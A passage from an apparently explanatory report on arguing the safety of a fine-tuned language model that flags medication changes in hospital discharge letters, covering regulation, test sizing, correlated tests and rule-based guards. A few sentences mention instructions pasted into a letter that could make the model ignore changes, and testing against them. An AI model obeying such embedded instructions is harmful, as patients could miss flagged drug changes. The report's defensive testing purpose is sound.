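Carmakers have had an AI safety specification, ISO/PAS 8800, since 2024. Aviation's nearest counterpart, ED-324, was due at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a workshop on safety-critical software. The slides also mention a draft functional safety standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix could matter to an integrator that uses one model to draft or label the data for another.

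Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, calls a system "pre-trained" if it finishes learning before deployment and doesn't change in operation. The word can mislead an integrator, because it covers a detector trained from scratch as well as a fine-tuned language model with fixed weights. Adelard mostly assumes pre-trained systems, because the developers of a system that kept learning would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe. An integrator can't cite this assumption as evidence that the regulator accepts base models with unseen training data.

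Adelard also recommends that engineers study the whole system, including the people in it, before they analyse the hazards of the AI component. The hospital would first ask what happens to a patient when the model misses a stopped drug, and who else might notice in time. If a second check reliably catches such misses, the hospital can tolerate more uncertainty about the model and rely less on the five premises.

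### The requirements side by side

Only the literal reading of Article 10 would make an integrator show that the supplier's training data meet quality requirements, and that is the reading integrators are least able to satisfy. The last column shows what an integrator would still be assuming if it followed each text and did nothing more.

| Text | Data behind the base model | Fine-tuning data | Final tests | Left to assumption |
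|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, off-the-shelf route | Supplier's documents, if sufficient | None, as there is no further training | Integrator's own test data, covering the operating domain | That the supplier's documents are accurate |
| EASA, transfer-learning route | No direct requirement, but checks on the model's functions, version and quality assurance | Nearly all the data objectives and all the learning objectives | Performance, stability and robustness | Determination, and displacement of any function the analysis misses |
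| EASA, change to an approved model | Records from the earlier approval | New data if the operating domain or function changes | Repeated on the changed system | That the earlier records still apply where nothing has changed |
| AI Act, Article 10 read literally | Relevant, representative, and as error-free and complete as possible | The same | The same for test data, plus accuracy and robustness | That somebody can review the pretraining data well enough |
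| AI Act, Article 10 read narrowly | None | Relevant, representative, and as error-free and complete as possible | The same for test data, plus accuracy and robustness | Determination and displacement |
| US Food and Drug Administration, 2025 draft | Identity of the pretraining data set and source of the model | Description of how the maker collected and prepared the data | Performance on independent data from the intended patients | Displacement, where the tests don't reach |

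## Which claims fine-tuning data can support, with a worked example

The hospital group can't defend the replacement claim, because its 12,000 letters contain no information about what the supplier's training left in the model. It can still use the letters in two more modest arguments. The first is the difference claim, which uses the letters to account for what fine-tuning changed and other evidence to cover the base model. The second relies on tests of the finished system and uses the letters to help explain why the results should also hold in real use.

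### What the difference claim needs from the supplier

A difference claim needs a fixed point of comparison. The hospital should record the prompt, the settings and a checksum of the base model, which is a short code that changes if any weight changes. The hospital also needs to know how well the base model reads discharge letters, whether it confuses drug names and whether it follows instructions pasted into a letter. If staff can type questions, the hospital also needs to know which requests the model refuses.

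Suppliers are likely to have tested only the refusals. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety, which covers questions such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in its context of use. Suppliers mostly test upstream safety, so the hospital has to answer the downstream questions by running the unadapted model on its own letters.

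Suppliers' documents rarely provide the missing information. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a large public repository. Almost all had a model card, a standard description of the model, and 376 had fields about safety. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, without explaining what the developer had tested or how the model had failed. Developers also rarely disclosed in a standard form whether a model had been trained on another model's output. A hospital that wanted an unrelated model to draft its training examples might therefore be unable to identify one. Download numbers had almost no relationship with the depth of the documentation.

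Even good supplier evidence goes out of date when the weights change. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a safety evaluation covers one specific version of a model. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware is enough to create a new version. The supplier's results are then useful mainly for showing which tests to repeat.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends that developers repeat these tests in every language the model will serve, including languages absent from the fine-tuning set. They should also have the same automatic judge score answers to harmless prompts, to check whether its scoring has shifted for the adapted model's answers. A native speaker should then read a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer.

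For the main task, the hospital can compare the two models letter by letter. Suppose that in a development batch of 3,000 letters with medication changes, the base model misses 150 and the adapted model misses 6, so the miss rate falls from 5% to 0.2%. If the base model flagged four of those six letters, fine-tuning has also caused four new misses, which can't be seen in the overall rate. The training letters may explain the improvement, but the hospital would have to investigate the four new misses before it could make the difference claim.

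### A mathematical version of the difference claim

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, show what a proof of this kind of claim would involve. They look for a region T of possible weights in which every model meets a requirement:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here θ′ is a set of weights, φ measures the model's error on an input x with correct answer y, E is the average over the conditions of use, and δ is the largest acceptable average error. In practice, T can be a box with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. If one weight may range from 0.35 to 0.47 and fine-tuning would move it to 0.52, the method sets it to 0.47.

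The original weights must also lie in T, so the base model must already meet the requirement and the method can only preserve good behaviour. The method works whatever data the integrator trains on, so this very strong form of the difference claim doesn't depend on the fine-tuning set.

The hospital couldn't realistically use the method on its 8-billion-parameter model. The calculated limits become less precise as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers can end up almost frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues demonstrated the method on image classifiers and on tasks such as detecting hate speech, which are much simpler than writing free text.

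### How much a clean test proves

A test of the finished system covers misses from any cause, including the supplier's training. Suppose the hospital collects 3,000 fresh letters that need a flag, and the system flags all of them. By the 3/n rule, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 such letters without a miss.

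Letters without a medication change don't count towards these totals, because they contain no change for the system to miss. If 60% of letters contain a change, the hospital has to collect 5,000 letters for the smaller test and 50,000 for the larger. If two pharmacists each spend four minutes on every letter, their combined time is about 670 hours for the smaller test and 6,700 for the larger.

A bound of 0.1% may also be too weak. If the group sends 100,000 letters with medication changes each year, up to 100 of them could go unflagged. The group would have to decide whether that is acceptable, given how many changes people miss now and how likely a family doctor or patient is to notice an unflagged change.

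Even one miss makes the same claim harder to support:

| Misses in the test | Upper bound on the miss rate from 3,000 letters | Letters needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 7,760 |

The hospital has to choose the number of letters in advance, because adding more until the result looks good would make the 95% figure wrong. It should also avoid a test that a good system would probably fail. A system with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 letters without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sizes the test to limit both kinds of mistake, passing a bad system and failing a good one. For the hospital, a test of about 19,500 letters that allowed up to 12 misses would pass the good system about four times in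 five, and a system with a miss rate of 0.1% only about one time in twenty.

Counting misses doesn't show whether the hospital has seen every kind of miss. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to bound the chance that the next input will cause a new kind of failure. Testers update the bound as results come in and can stop once it falls below a limit they have set. If every development batch still revealed a new way to miss a stopped drug, the hospital would have good reason to delay the final test.

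### The assumptions behind the bound

The calculation assumes that each test letter is an independent draw from the conditions of use, that the system stays the same, and that the testers judge the results accurately. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that the claim can be undermined if any of these assumptions is false.

Letters by the same doctor aren't fully independent, because doctors reuse phrases. Suppose the 3,000 letters come from 150 doctors, 20 from each, and the correlation between misses on two letters by the same doctor is 0.2. A standard correction gives

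effective number of letters = 3,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 625.

The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. If the test found no misses, the hospital couldn't measure the correlation, because it would have none to compare. It could reduce the correlation's effect by taking only one or two letters from each of many doctors.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study how an assessor should reason when tests may not be independent. In some of their scenarios, a run with no failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few. One possible reason is that a long run without failures may only show that the tests were too similar.

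The letters also have to match the way people will use the system. Suppose the system misses 0.05% of changes in letters about adults and 1% in letters about children. A hospital group in which children account for 2% of the letters would have a miss rate of about 0.07%, while a children's hospital using the same system would have a rate of 1%. The group could collect 3,000 letters in less than two weeks, but it should spread them over several months, because junior doctors change posts and drug shortages change prescribing.

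A good overall result can hide a bad one for a small group. The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/n rule also applies to subgroups. The rule is a poor approximation for very small ones, so the hospital should use the exact formula for them. If the test includes only six letters about men who take tamoxifen and the system flags all six, the upper bound on the miss rate for such letters is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. The hospital would need about 300 of these letters to lower the bound to 1%. It could include extra letters about rare cases, but would then have to weight the results by how often those cases occur in use.

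The claim also applies only to the version tested, so the hospital needs a new test if it retrains the model or changes the prompt.

Finally, the answer key may be wrong. The guidance paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting a report that there were none. If the pharmacists who prepare the answers overlook the same stopped drug as the system, the hospital's test won't count the miss. Two pharmacists should therefore read each letter separately and settle any disagreements before they see the system's answer.

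### Restricting the output to "flag" or "no flag"

In the original design, the model writes a list of medication changes. The hospital could instead have the software read only the probabilities that the model gives to two answers, "flag" and "no flag". The software would flag a letter when

P(flag) / (P(flag) + P(no flag)) ≥ t.

With t at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the system flags a letter unless the model assigns "no flag" more than 95% of the combined probability. This should reduce misses but increase false alarms. The software can also flag any letter that is too long for the model or that causes an error.

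Many leftover capabilities become harmless under this design. The model might still be able to write dangerous code or imitate a villain, but that text couldn't reach anybody. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes a similar point about a medical advice system, which doesn't need to query its language model about making chemical weapons and should be unable to. The containment premise also becomes much narrower, because the hospital only has to show that fine-tuning hasn't damaged the flagging. But pharmacists lose the list of changes and the option to ask questions, and they have to read every flagged letter.

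Even with the restriction, bias can make the model miss cases it should flag. If the tamoxifen bias makes the model answer "no flag" for a man whose dose has changed, the software will accept the answer. A mistaken match between two drug names, or a pasted instruction to ignore the changes, could have the same effect.

To check for known biases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating a decision with the person's race or gender changed and comparing the results. The hospital could run each letter twice in this way and flag it if the answers differ. They consider this weak evidence. Changing "Mr" to "Mrs" would also leave other clues to the patient's gender, such as an appointment at a prostate clinic.

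### What a simple second check adds

Many discharge letters list the drugs the patient took on admission and the drugs they should take at home. Ordinary software can compare the two lists and flag any drug or dose that differs, and engineers can read and test every rule it uses. The hospital should let this second check add a flag but never remove one, so that it can't cause a miss. The comparison doesn't use the patient's sex, so the tamoxifen bias can't affect it.

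The rules will miss some letters. For example, a doctor might write "carry on as before, but leave out the water tablet" and include no lists. Suppose the model misses 1 in 1,000 letters that need a flag, and the rules miss 1 in 10. If they failed independently, both would miss only 1 in 10,000. But both are likely to miss a vague letter. If the rules miss half of the letters that the model misses, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000.

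Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combining different kinds of component usually makes a system more reliable, but they say there is no feasible way to confirm that the components fail independently. The hospital should therefore test the model and the rules as one system, and claim only the bound from that test.

The second check would also help after launch, because if the rules began to overrule the model more often, the letters or the software might have changed. The hospital should have a pharmacist read a random sample of the letters that neither check flagged, say one in fifty, because nobody would otherwise see them. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, so the hospital can't rely on pharmacists to notice missing flags on their own.

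### The completed hospital argument

The hospital can now claim with 95% confidence that this version of the system, including the second check, misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 letters that contain a medication change. The claim applies to the kinds of letters its four sites currently send. The table shows how much of each original premise still holds, the evidence for it, and the main remaining objection.

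| Premise | What the hospital can claim | Evidence | Remaining objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | The 12,000 letters cover the known sites, layouts, specialties and drugs, and their labels are accurate | Counts for each category, and a second review of a random sample | Nobody can list every way in which letters vary |
| Determination | The system flags correctly under the tested conditions, whatever the cause | No misses in 3,000 fresh letters | Rare kinds of letter may be missing from the test |
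| Displacement | Leftovers from the supplier's training can do harm only through a wrong answer about a flag | Restricted output, the second check, and tests with pasted instructions, similar drug names and matched pairs of letters | An unknown association could still cause misses |
| Containment | Fine-tuning has not made flagging worse on the kinds of letter tested | Letter-by-letter comparison with the base model | New misses may occur in other kinds of letter |
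| Readability | Reviewers have looked for the faults they know about | Review records, the origin of every example, and automated screening | The letters may teach something that no reviewer can see |

The hospital no longer claims that its letters determine the model's behaviour or that a review reveals everything the model learns from them. The test could detect misses caused by a hidden pattern in the training letters even if nobody found the pattern, provided the misses were common enough.

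The fine-tuning data still help the hospital interpret the test, because well-chosen letters with accurate labels are a reason to start with more confidence in the system. Suppose the system's miss rate must be either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. A test of 3,000 letters with no misses is about 15 times as likely at the lower rate. If the hospital was 50% confident of the lower rate before the test, it should now be 94% confident. If it started at 10%, it should reach only 62%.

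Salako and Zhao find that, under their conservative method, operational testing is futile without enough initial confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rough idea of how much prior evidence can help. If a system has run for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. Strong prior reasons to believe that it has few or no faults might justify expecting another 10n hours without failure.

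They doubt that developers can easily establish such confidence for machine learning, because developers have limited control over what a model learns. Careful choice of training data offers some control, but they note that this approach isn't available for applications built on pretrained language models. Fine-tuning data restore some of that control to the hospital, but nobody has a reliable way to convert 12,000 good letters into a starting probability. The hospital should therefore report the test result separately from its judgement about the letters.

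### Where the confidence should come from

Bloomfield and Rushby favour putting as little trust as possible in a learned component, an approach they call the *dependability perspective*. Engineers accept that the component may fail and surround it with simpler parts, called guards, that can detect a failure or limit the damage. The alternative is to build confidence in the model itself through careful training and testing. They see a continuous range of positions between the two.

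Testing alone can't support very demanding claims. A critical failure in an airliner has to be rarer than about once in a billion hours, and testing one system for that long would take around 115,000 years. Aviation meets the standard because engineers understand how the aircraft's conventional systems work, but nobody understands a large neural network that well. A simple guard can provide strong assurance even if the model behind it is unreliable. Similarly, in nuclear power stations, separate control and limitation systems handle most situations, but the safety guarantee comes from a third system that shuts the reactor down.

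For the hospital, this is a strong argument for using ordinary software to compare the two drug lists. The comparison works the same way whatever the model learned from the web or from its fine-tuning set. However, a guard has to be able to detect the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car may need machine learning to recognise other road users. Likewise, a guard would probably need another language model to reliably find a change that a doctor mentions only in ordinary prose.

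Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make the case for assessing the learned component directly. Engineers have to divide a safety target for the whole system among its parts, which they can't do well without an estimate of how often each part fails. The researchers combine information about how people will use the component with evidence about how reliably it handles different inputs. In simplified form,

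overall miss rate = sum over all kinds of input of (share of use × miss rate for that kind).

Suppose 90% of the hospital's letters are ordinary, with a miss rate of 0.02%, and the other 10% use ward abbreviations, with a miss rate of 0.5%. The overall miss rate is 0.068%, and nearly three-quarters of the misses are in the letters with abbreviations. The hospital would then know to add more of those letters to its fine-tuning set, whereas a guard would only limit the harm from the misses.

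Dong and colleagues designed their method for classifiers, so it suits a system that answers only "flag" or "no flag". But part of their evidence comes from testing whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. That makes sense for images, where a small change rarely alters the correct answer, but adding "not" to a letter can reverse the correct answer.

Some researchers object to relying so heavily on tests at the end. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and not just because they don't crash during tests. This is a problem for any integrator, because it can't examine the decisions its supplier made during pretraining. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places evidence about the model within a safety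 case for the whole system. Its argument for purpose-specific models depends heavily on training and test data, while its argument for general-purpose models depends more on evaluations and independent audits. The hospital's model is a general-purpose one adapted to a specific purpose, so it would need both arguments.

The hospital has good reason to prefer the guard for letters with complete drug lists, but it has to rely mainly on the model's measured performance for changes that appear only in prose. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that valid statistical testing may be enough when a system needs only modest confidence, but they associate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with weak assurance. The hospital's result would therefore support a system that helps pharmacists find changes, but it would be weak support for letting them stop checking unflagged letters if a single miss could kill a patient.

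### Substitutes for the missing data

An integrator can also try to learn more about a model's pretraining. A few developers publish the data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases the training text and code for its OLMo models. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus models in 2025, with documentation and tools for reconstructing the training data.

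Nobody could review all of that data by hand, because Apertus learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which would take one person more than 80,000 years to read without a break. But the hospital could search for particular problems, such as passages that confuse two drug names, and check whether a public medical test appears in the training data. This would partly repair the displacement premise and make public test results easier to interpret. It wouldn't repair readability, because a search finds only what somebody knows to look for, and a false statement in the data doesn't prove that the model learned it. The weights are free, so the hospital would mainly pay for storage, computing and staff time. The model might also be less accurate than the best model whose data are secret.

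If the hospital trained a small model from scratch, the argument would not need the displacement and containment premises. This is more realistic for a model that only answers "flag" or "no flag" than for one that has to write text, but the hospital would probably need many more than 12,000 labelled letters. It would also have to supply knowledge that a pretrained model already has, for example by adding a dictionary that links Eltroxin to levothyroxine. The small model might still be less accurate on unusual wording. If the hospital used the adapted language model to label the extra letters, the argument would need the displacement premise again, because the small model could copy the adapted model's mistakes.

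The hospital could instead use the small model as an additional check on the language model. The small model would have learned no associations from the web, so some of its mistakes should differ from the language model's. The hospital would still have to test the two together, since both might fail on the same badly written letters.

The remaining option is to buy access to the supplier's evidence. A contract could require the supplier to keep one version available, disclose which other models' output it used in training, and give advance notice of changes. An independent auditor could search the training data for problems that the hospital names, without showing the hospital the data. Like published data, this would partly repair displacement, and it could also help show that the test letters were new to the model. It would require money and bargaining power that a single hospital group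 may not have, and the hospital would have to trust the auditor's search.

The hospital's most practical first step is to run its current choice of model and an open-data model on the same development letters. If they miss changes at similar rates, the open-data model is the better starting point, because the hospital can investigate its training data when it finds a strange miss. If the open-data model misses many more changes, access to its data is unlikely to make up for the extra risk to patients.
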